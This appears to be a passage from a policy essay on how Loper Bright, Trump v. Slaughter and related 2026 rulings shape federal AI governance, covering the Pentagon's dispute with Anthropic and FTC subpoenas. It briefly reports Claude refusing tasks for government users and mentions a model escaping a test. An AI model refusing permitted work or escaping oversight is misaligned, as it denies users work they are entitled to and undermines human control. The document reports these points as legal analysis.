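The Trump administration's biggest test of this strategy concerns endangered animals. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" such an animal, and defines "take" with ten verbs, including "hunt," "shoot," "trap" and "harm." From 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service counted some destruction of habitat as harm. Under its 1981 definition, a landowner could break the law by damaging habitat so badly that animals died or were injured because they could not breed, feed or find shelter. The Supreme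 Court upheld that definition 6–3 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Justice Scalia argued in dissent that "harm," like the verbs around it, covers only acts aimed at particular animals.

In July 2026, two federal wildlife agencies repealed the definition and adopted Scalia's reasoning. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) said the agencies based the change on Loper Bright, which it reads as requiring agencies to follow a statute's single best meaning.

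But the agencies could have made the same change under Chevron, as they say in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). The 1995 ruling held only that the broad definition was permissible, and Justice O'Connor wrote at the time that the agency could narrow it later. Under Chevron, the agencies would have had to show in court only that the narrower reading was reasonable. Now they must convince a judge that Scalia was right. Loper Bright has therefore made this repeal harder to defend, although the administration cites it as the reason for acting.

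The decision does give the administration another advantage. If the statute has only one lawful reading, the agencies can present the repeal as a legal duty and do less to justify it as policy. They argued that they had no discretion and so did not have to study the environmental effects, though they also claimed a standard exemption from such studies. Commenters estimated that people had spent about $483 million on habitat under the old system, and that the proposal had already discouraged another $300 million in investment. The agencies replied that interests depending on an unlawful rule deserve little or no weight.

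That approach is risky because courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave. If a judge finds that destroying habitat can be "harm," the agencies will have little policy analysis to fall back on.

Their opponents do not ask for deference either. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America's Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) argues that the statute's language forbids harming species by destroying habitat. Jane Davenport, a lawyer for another group that is suing, told Stevenson that finding the best reading is "the court's job, not the agency's job." Jeffrey McCoy of the conservative Pacific Legal Foundation thinks Loper Bright gave agencies an opening to revisit old definitions and left open how firmly courts must follow precedents that relied on Chevron. Opponents say the 1995 majority did its own analysis, using dictionaries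 among other things, so its reading should still carry weight.

The repeal took effect on September 14, 2026. On October 7, the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to rule for the government in four of the lawsuits, according to *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026). A group of 21 attorneys general has also sued. If the courts adopt Scalia's reading, a later administration will need Congress to restore the habitat protections. It will need Congress to remove them if the courts find the broader reading best. Either ruling would be consistent with neutrality, but while the cases continue, landowners can clear habitat that a later ruling may not restore.

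### Are judges ruling by party?

Neutral doctrine could still produce partisan results if judges apply it differently to each party's rules. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026), Arvind Salem joined Holm and Goodwin to look for this in their earlier set of 91 cases. They left out eight, mainly because precedent had settled them or because magistrate judges, whom presidents do not appoint, had decided them. For each of the other 83, they recorded the party of the president who appointed the judge and of the administration that adopted the interpretation.

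They looked at how judges framed each case rather than who won. Judges could strike down rules they disliked by calling the statute unambiguous, or uphold rules they favored by finding that the statute gave the agency discretion.

| Judge appointed by | Interpretation from | Cases | Judge called the text unambiguous | Judge found discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican president | Democratic administration | 39 | 12 (31%) | 7 (18%) |
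| Republican president | Republican administration | 14 | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) |
| Democratic president | Republican administration | 12 | 2 (17%) | 3 (25%) |
| Democratic president | Democratic administration | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

In the other 48 cases, judges looked for the best reading of an ambiguous text.

The first row fits the theory that judges frame cases to suit their politics, but the others give it little support. Republican appointees reviewing Republican interpretations used the two framings equally often. For each party's interpretations, Democratic appointees found discretion in just one more case than they found clear text. Salem and his coauthors concede that their data are too limited for firm conclusions, but they see "predictable patterns" of judges ruling in line with their preferences.

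Mulvey replied three days later in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026). His objection to the sample size is sound. Republican appointees called the text unambiguous in 31 percent of cases about Democratic interpretations and 21 percent of cases about Republican ones. Groups this small would show a gap at least that wide more often than not, even if party made no difference. The gap between Republican and Democratic appointees reviewing Democratic interpretations is larger, at 31 to 11 percent, but chance would produce one that size nearly one time in five. Mulvey also compares the sample with the nearly 3,000 trial court decisions that cite Loper Bright, but this comparison is weaker because, as he acknowledges, many of them mention the case only in passing.

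Mulvey also objects that the study has no baseline. It does not show how many rules each party issued or how legally ambitious they were, so it cannot explain why 57 of the 83 cases involved Democratic interpretations. This objection is valid too, but it undermines his own explanation that Democratic administrations are more likely to stretch their authority. Timing may be a simpler explanation, since the cases come from the first 14 months after June 2024, when most of the recent rules available to challenge were Biden's.

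Mulvey's point about random assignment is only partly right. Trial courts generally assign cases to judges at random, but plaintiffs have some choice of court, and some courthouses have only one or two judges. Of the 57 cases about Democratic interpretations, 39 went to Republican appointees. Without knowing which judges sat in each court, nobody can tell whether challengers picked friendly courts. A better study could use random assignment to compare Republican and Democratic appointees within the same court, since they should receive similar cases.

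### Did Chevron restrain judges?

The study also cannot show that Loper Bright caused any partisan pattern, because it has no cases from before 2024. Barnett and colleagues provide an earlier comparison. They reused Barnett and Walker's data on appeals court cases from 2003 to 2013 to study the judges' politics. They classified an interpretation as liberal if it favored groups such as employees, immigrants or taxpayers, and as conservative if it favored those such as employers, prosecutors or companies accused of pollution. They estimated each judge's ideology from the politics of the president and home-state senators involved in the appointment.

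Smaller studies had suggested that judges' politics influenced their decisions even under Chevron. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found that, in about 170 decisions in Washington, panels were 31 percent more likely to defer when they agreed with the agency's policy. Barnett and colleagues added the missing comparison with cases in which judges did not apply Chevron. These are their model's estimates of how often the most liberal and most conservative panels would accept each kind of reading.

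| Agency's reading | Panel | Accepted without Chevron | Accepted with Chevron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Most liberal | 81% | 91% |
| Liberal | Most conservative | 18% | 66% |
| Conservative | Most conservative | 60% | 74% |
| Conservative | Most liberal | 24% | 51% |

(The article's introduction gives 18 percent instead of 24 for the last row, but 24 fits the gap it reports between the panels.)

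For liberal readings, the gap between the two extremes was 63 percentage points without Chevron and 25 with it. For conservative readings, it was 36 without Chevron and 23 with it. Without Chevron, an agency's chances therefore depended much more on which judges heard its case.

The figures also give some support to the claim that ending deference hurts one side more. If an agency had an even chance of drawing judges from either extreme, its liberal readings would lose 29 points without Chevron and its conservative ones about 20. But "liberal" does not always mean more regulation. The tax rule that 3M defeated would count as a conservative reading, because it favored the tax collector.

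These estimates probably exaggerate what will happen now. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *The Politics of Selecting Chevron Deference*, expected politics to drive judges' decisions about whether to apply Chevron, which would make judges look more partisan in the cases without deference. The estimates are also imprecise, because in the regression behind the table, the terms that measure how far Chevron weakened the effect of ideology have standard errors about as large as the terms. Barnett and colleagues warn against reading such terms alone, but the large standard errors are still a reason for caution about how much the gaps narrowed.

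Chevron also did not stop judges from framing cases to suit their views. Conservative panels were up to 21 percent more likely than liberal ones to call a statute clear when they reviewed a liberal agency interpretation, and liberal panels were up to 14 percent more likely to do so when they reviewed a conservative one. Having judges from both parties on a panel made no measurable difference. If later research confirms the pattern that Salem and colleagues suspect, some of it may therefore continue what judges already did under Chevron.

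Defenders of Loper Bright object to treating agreement among judges as a virtue. Law & Liberty's *Chevron Bias, Illustrated by Statistics* argues that judges naturally disagree less when a doctrine stops them from using their own judgment. This is a fair point about the numbers, since judges with different legal philosophies can honestly read the same law differently, but it does not help an agency or a company that needs to know whether a rule will survive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Chevron and the Politicization of Law (or, Chevron Step Three)* argues more broadly that Chevron increased politicization across government, even if it made judges less partisan. The net neutrality reversals support this argument.

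### What would happen to a lenient AI rule?

Suppose Congress required safety tests for "new models," and a later administration issued a rule that a fine-tuned model never counts as new. Under Chevron, a court might well have upheld that rule if the statute was ambiguous. Now a court could decide that a fine-tuned model with significantly different abilities is new, and strike down the exemption. It would apply the same test if another administration counted every minor update as a new model. If the statute let the agency define the term, a court would give both rules similar leeway.

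A lenient federal rule would be especially vulnerable in court if the agency also tried to use it to override stricter state AI laws, because judges would decide for themselves whether Congress had given the agency that power.

The strict rule might still attract more lawsuits. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete injury, and a developer that must pay for extra tests can easily show one. Someone who fears that an untested model will help a terrorist may not be able to show one. A state or a company that sells testing services might have a better chance. An administration could also avoid a lawsuit over the meaning of "new model" by issuing no rule and rarely enforcing the statute.

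It is hard to predict how judges would divide over AI rules. Under Barnett and colleagues' method, most strict AI rules would probably count as liberal because they restrict companies. But a rule meant to keep biological weapons from terrorists might appeal to conservative judges.

Timing matters too. A court that mistakenly struck down a strict rule could leave dangerous models untested until Congress acted. If it instead struck down a lenient rule, it could require tests from then on, but it could not recall copies of models that developers had already published for download.

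## Do industry influence and presidential control change the case?

Industry influence and presidential control both weaken the argument that courts should defer to agencies because agencies are experts. An agency that depends on AI companies for its information, or takes its legal positions from the White House, may not act on its own specialists' judgment. But ending deference is only a partial remedy, because companies can also influence Congress and the courts, and a president can weaken a law by not enforcing it.

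### How companies capture a regulator

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use "regulatory capture" for cases in which industry influence leads to policies that harm the public interest. Economists first described capture as a trade in which an agency protects an industry in return for political support. According to *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), later researchers looked more at what lobbyists supply, including information and help that busy officials lack the resources to produce. Lobbyists are often former officials or their former staff, who can also offer personal contacts.

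*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that industry influence doesn't have to be corrupt. An honest official who hears mostly from a company's engineers may come to see a problem the way they do.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three. For example, an agency may have to rely on the company that hopes to sell a model to find out whether extra training on chemistry papers has made the model dangerous.

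Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. A large developer might welcome expensive safety requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could also press a central AI regulator to keep useful products off the market.

### Have AI companies captured their regulators?

Researchers have found many attempts to influence AI policy but much less proof that they succeeded. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of capture, though such coverage is better evidence of what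 companies tried than of what they achieved. They identified 27 patterns and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical information. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

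However, citations are a poor measure of how much an agency depends on a company. A developer that describes its own unpublished safety test may cite nothing and still give the agency information it cannot get elsewhere. Trade associations, which usually represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them. Companies also have a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

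Studies of other federal rules disagree about how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Yackee and others finding that wealthy commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments to build a record that will hold up in court.

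### Are courts harder to capture?

Chevron deference could protect a captured agency. If developers had persuaded an agency to exempt every fine-tuned model from safety tests, a court might have had to accept the exemption under Chevron. A court can now reject it. Judges are also harder to lobby than agency officials, because they have life tenure and are not allowed to discuss a pending case privately with one side.

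But a captured agency can also drop proposals, ignore violations or choose easy safety tests, and the end of Chevron deference does little to prevent this. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about similar outcomes.

Large companies also have advantages outside the agencies. They can lobby the legislators who decide how much power an agency gets, pay for years of litigation and expert briefs, and often have some choice of court. Under Chevron, a company that failed to persuade an agency would usually lose in court too if the statute was ambiguous. Now it can repeat its argument to a judge who owes the agency no deference. Ending deference therefore helps the public if developers have captured the agency, but otherwise it helps developers. Nobody has good evidence about which situation will be more common in AI.

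### The end of independent agencies

Congress tried to protect the experts at some agencies from politics by making those agencies independent. Members of the FTC serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This did not necessarily keep industry out. William Humphrey, a political appointee who joined the commission in 1925, had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him for political reasons, but in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court held that Roosevelt had no power to do so.

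President Trump's February 2025 order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), extended White House review to independent agencies' significant rules. It also lets the president's budget office stop those agencies from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions, but not its supervision of banks.

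Another part of the order bears more directly on deference because it makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. Officials may not take a contrary position in regulations, guidance or court without permission. Suppose the FTC's specialists concluded that releasing a model without safety tests was an unfair practice, but the attorney general disagreed. The commission would have to follow the attorney general, and a court that deferred to the commission would be accepting a view that the commission's own experts had rejected.

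A month after the order, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held on June 29 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss officials who use it. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

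The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenting justices expected the ruling to affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others. On the same day, the Court upheld job protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. The Court left open the status of some specialized courts and of officials below the heads of agencies.

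The main effect of *Slaughter* on AI governance is that Congress probably can no longer create an independent commission that writes and enforces AI safety rules. The three leading AI bills of late 2026 would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department, which the president already controlled before the ruling. Congress might still be able to protect an expert body from presidential control if it only tests models and reports to Congress, because the justices suggested that gathering information for legislators need not involve executive power.

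Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority vote, before an agency acts. If the president's party held three of five seats, a four-vote rule would force it to win over someone from the other party. But the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. That would be a serious drawback in an AI emergency.

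### Deferring to the president

Chevron rested partly on agencies' expertise and partly on their accountability to an elected president. *Slaughter* weakens the expertise justification and strengthens the accountability one. Law professor Steve Vladeck notes in his newsletter that greater presidential control undermines a common criticism of deference, since it is harder to complain that courts are deferring to unelected officials if an elected president directs those officials.

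Justice Scalia defended Chevron on these grounds in 1989, writing that if Congress leaves a policy question open, "it must be answered by the Executive." White quotes this passage in *The who's and what's of presidential power* to show that Chevron deference was largely deference to the president. The Court has ended that deference while letting presidents choose who runs agencies. Wildermuth (2026) attributes the difference to the source of law. The Court bases its removal decisions on the Constitution and a strong theory of presidential power, while *Loper Bright* follows the text of the Administrative Procedure Act.

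The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed about how much expertise was at stake. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that independence does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often only makes agencies more obedient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should also depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good". Yet the old system gave experts only partial independence from the president, and she acknowledged that the FTC's priorities had changed with each recent administration even while its members had job protection.

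At oral argument, Justice Kagan described the old system as a bargain in which Congress gave agencies broad rulemaking powers because the president did not fully control them. Without that limit, she said, the president would have "massive uncontrolled, unchecked power". Smarick observes in *Did Justice Kagan debilitate the administrative state?* that her argument could backfire. If rulemaking is a form of legislating, as she said, the Court might decide that agencies should do much less of it.

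Justice Gorsuch took up that idea in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He agreed that the president could fire Slaughter, but worried that presidents could now combine the powers of many agencies against a company they disliked. He wants courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate. Such limits could threaten a law that lets an agency define "frontier model", although such laws are the safest way to give an agency flexibility after *Loper Bright*. He also pointed out that Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because presidents tend to veto bills that reduce their authority.

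### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 show why it matters whose judgment a court accepts. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

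These positions are partly compatible, since someone can accept light guardrails and oppose strict ones. But the president's tone changed faster than the evidence about AI risk. An agency that followed the president closely might have read the same statute differently in September and November.

Even under Chevron, courts would not have deferred to passing remarks like these. The greater danger is that an agency turns a president's view into a rule after a year or two, and a court then accepts it as expert judgment. Bressman and Stack found that agencies rarely reversed readings that courts had upheld under Chevron, but they note that Trump has sought unprecedented control over agency policy, so their count may be a poor guide to the future.

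### What to want without knowing who will be president

People who worry about catastrophic risk could reasonably want more deference, less deference, or laws that make deference matter less. A simple calculation shows how much the choice depends on what Congress has already done. Suppose that the next president is equally likely to be cautious or relaxed about AI, and that agencies win 71 percent of cases with deference and 57 percent without it.

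The argument for deference is strongest when the only relevant law is an old consumer statute. In that case, a cautious president would issue a safety rule and a relaxed one would do nothing. Deference would raise the overall chance of having a rule that survives in court from 28.5 to 35.5 percent. It would do no harm under the relaxed president, who would not need a court's approval to do nothing.

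Now suppose Congress has already required safety tests for "new models". A cautious president would extend the tests to more fine-tuned models, while a relaxed one would exempt models that the law's best reading covers. Deference would make either rule 14 percentage points more likely to survive. If the two presidents were equally likely, and the extension added one unit of safety while the exemption removed two, deference would on average add 0.07 units through the extension and remove 0.14 through the exemption. Someone who expected Congress to pass a good law might therefore prefer judges who enforced its best reading against every president. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation likewise says *Loper Bright* will sometimes help and sometimes hurt any administration.

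But that calculation assumes the relaxed president would enforce the law if a court struck down the exemption. A court's independent reading of the law protects people only if someone can and will enforce it. If weak enforcement would still do more than half the damage after such a ruling, deference would again be the better choice.

Another reason to want less deference is that a president might abuse AI powers. The FRONTIER Act allows the suspension of models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk," and a president could use that power against a developer that had criticized the administration. A judge who interpreted the phrase independently could make such abuse harder, but might also delay an urgently needed suspension.

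Congress could make deference matter less by writing the basic safety duties into the statute and making it easier for agencies to strengthen them than to weaken them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make weakening easier, because officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it. A president less concerned about AI risk could loosen the law by raising the threshold, and a more cautious successor would then need Congress to lower it again.

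## Which federal controls on frontier AI does deference affect?

Deference affects few of the current federal controls on frontier AI. Chevron deference applied mainly to binding rules, and no federal agency has issued a binding safety rule for frontier models. Officials rely on voluntary testing, demands for information and the government's power as a customer. The end of Chevron deference would matter more if Congress passed a bill that let the government block a model's release.

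| Measure | Legal basis | Doubtful words | Who could sue? | Would Chevron have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework (August 2026) | Executive order | None that bind a developer | Probably nobody, while it stays voluntary | No |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Consent, plus a law on voluntary standards | None that bind outsiders | At most, the companies that signed | No |
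| Reporting demand (2023) and proposed rule (2024) | Defense Production Act | "necessary or appropriate" | Any developer that had to report | Possibly, if the rule had become final |
| FTC subpoenas (2026) | FTC Act | "unfair or deceptive" | The recipient, by refusing to comply | No |
| "Any lawful use" contract term (2026) | The government's freedom to choose suppliers | "lawful" | A supplier, with little chance of success | No |
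| Exclusion of Anthropic (2026) | Supply chain law of 2018 | "manipulate", "deny" | The excluded supplier | Probably not |
| Separate designation of Anthropic (2026) | Defense procurement law of 2011 | "adversary", "subvert" | The designated supplier | No |

Export controls on AI chips are another important federal power, but Congress has largely shielded them from ordinary judicial review.

### Voluntary testing

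On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. Two months later, a White House official confirmed that a voluntary framework for evaluating the models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. The White House classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It did not publish the rest of the framework, which is unclassified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

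Some of the White House's framework for vetting AI models has leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework deals with the cybersecurity risks of the best American models and exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download.

A developer that declines to share a model breaks no law, so a court has nothing to interpret. If officials punished the developer for declining, it could sue over the punishment. The White House also did not publish this framework, which creates a problem of fair notice that Loper Bright does not solve.

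The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models with their developers' consent. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose governing statute lets it develop standards and support voluntary commitments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the statute does not let NIST enforce those standards or penalize noncompliance. Even under Chevron deference, which could broaden an ambiguous power, NIST could not have used this statute to create a licensing system.

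### Demands for information

President Biden's October 2023 order went further, because its reporting requirement for the largest models was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports from the developers of such models and the owners of very large computing clusters. The department had not finished the rule when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The proposal seems to have gone no further, though no court had blocked it.

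If the rule had become final and a developer had sued, the government would have had a fairly good case even without Chevron deference, because courts treat words like "appropriate" and "discretion" as delegating a choice. A judge would still have asked whether the reports served the Act's purpose. Mark and Scher doubt that they did, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defense, while Biden's order aimed to prevent future AI accidents. They consider the Act too risky a basis for AI regulation, although they acknowledge that nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it. Dean Ball, the AI policy writer, thought the Act clearly allowed the reporting requirement.

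The government could have answered that the military already used frontier models and needed to know how capable and secure they were. Chevron deference would have helped the government only if a judge had found the question close.

A rule under the same Act that stopped developers from releasing models would probably have failed before 2024 too. The Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of private contracts, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and collect information. Mark and Scher argue that a generous reading of it might let the government require reports about large training runs, but not restrict a release. The major questions doctrine would also have required clear authorization from Congress for such a rule.

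The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information without issuing a new rule. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

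A company that objects can refuse to comply, leaving the FTC to ask a court to enforce the demand. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. This lenient standard predates *Chevron* by more than 30 years, and *Loper Bright* did not change it. The FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices covers most businesses, so a developer would struggle to argue that its safety promises fall outside the agency's authority.

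The words would cause the FTC more trouble if it sued, because it would have to show, for instance, that a model's escape from a test had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. But the FTC seldom received Chevron deference, so it lost little when Chevron was overruled. Its subpoenas give the government a fairly quick way to learn about an incident, though not to set a safety standard. The subpoenas may still change developers' behavior. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

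### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important court rulings on federal action against a frontier developer came from a dispute over contract terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute's history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department (now also called the Department of War) to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

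Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company sued in two courts.

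Courts have little power over the "any lawful use" clause itself. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers, so a developer that dislikes the clause can usually only turn down the work. For a developer that needs the business, the clause has much the same effect as a regulation, but the department could write it without interpreting a statute.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her case concerned the 2011 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. She read those words to mean covert attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The government argued that it deserved great deference because it specializes in predicting supply chain risks. Lin answered that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because nothing in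 the record suggested that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models.

She also found that the department had ignored required safeguards. For example, its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. In her view the department had also violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it. The designation would have failed even under Chevron deference.

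The 2018 law is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. A company challenging an exclusion must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. That court ruled two to one for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

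*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the judges came to read the law differently. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a hostile motive, so the majority asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Henderson, dissenting, used similar methods but also drew on the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was targeting deliberate subversion through deception. She objected that the majority's reading would make a contractor a risk merely for enforcing contract limits that the department considered unreasonable. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also faults the majority for relying on a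 dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The majority interpreted the words itself, as Loper Bright requires, and the government still won. A court's best reading of a statute can therefore give an agency more power than its critics expect. Chevron deference would probably not have applied, because Hegseth acted without a rulemaking or a formal hearing.

The court said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". Courts deferred to the government on national security long before Chevron, and Loper Bright did not end that practice. This deference may matter more for frontier AI than Chevron deference did.

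The two laws' wording explains part of the conflict between the rulings. The government made the same point in September, telling the appeals court that the designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also saw the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It added that a dispute about an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that one such refusal happened because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She also found that once the military had installed Claude, Anthropic could not access it or enforce its contract terms by technical means.

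At the May hearing, two appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company were enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so if unpredictability is the test, the government could exclude any developer it distrusts.

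On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

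### Does weaker rulemaking lead to soft law?

Ball worries that Loper Bright will push agencies toward soft law, meaning guidance, voluntary agreements and informal requests that influence conduct without binding rules. In Hyperdimensional he credits the idea to Adam Thierer, another technology policy writer, who observed that much of AI policy already avoided the formal rulemaking that Chevron applied to. If courts are more likely to strike down a formal rule, an agency has more reason to issue a recommendation instead. Courts seldom review recommendations, because a plaintiff normally has to show that an agency made a final decision with legal consequences and that the decision caused an injury. A company may also choose not to sue so that it stays on good terms with its regulator.

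Ball fears that agencies will go "further into the mountains" to escape the courts, rather than policy returning to Congress as supporters of Loper Bright hope. He cites a 2024 case about officials who had privately pressed social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

The August 2026 framework looks like what Ball and Thierer predicted. It is informal, the public cannot read it, and nobody has an obvious way to challenge it. But Loper Bright is at most a minor cause. Biden's White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, when Chevron was still in force, and the policies Thierer described also date from that period.

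The Trump administration had other reasons to choose a voluntary framework. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, it wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the US would lose the AI race to China. It had no statute that clearly let it require testing. The White House finished the framework in about 60 days, while an important rule usually takes years, and a binding rule would have been hard to keep secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", but their criticism is not evidence that fear of the courts produced the strategy. A case in which an agency replaced a planned binding AI rule with guidance after its lawyers warned about Loper Bright would better support the soft-law argument.

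The Anthropic case also shows that courts can review informal commands. The government argued that Hegseth's announcement about military contractors was not a final decision, partly because he had no authority to make it. Lin rejected this because Hegseth had told contractors to obey immediately, and they risked losing military work if they did not. She cited a 2003 ruling that treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding regulation. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on doing business with Anthropic, so she struck it down.

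However, Hegseth issued his order publicly, and Anthropic was willing to fight it. A developer that gets a private email suggesting a delay might agree to it. It might also hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" 30-day preview after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Soft law works partly because the government can resort to binding powers, and courts tend to defer most when the government invokes national security to use those powers.

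### When a mistake cannot be undone

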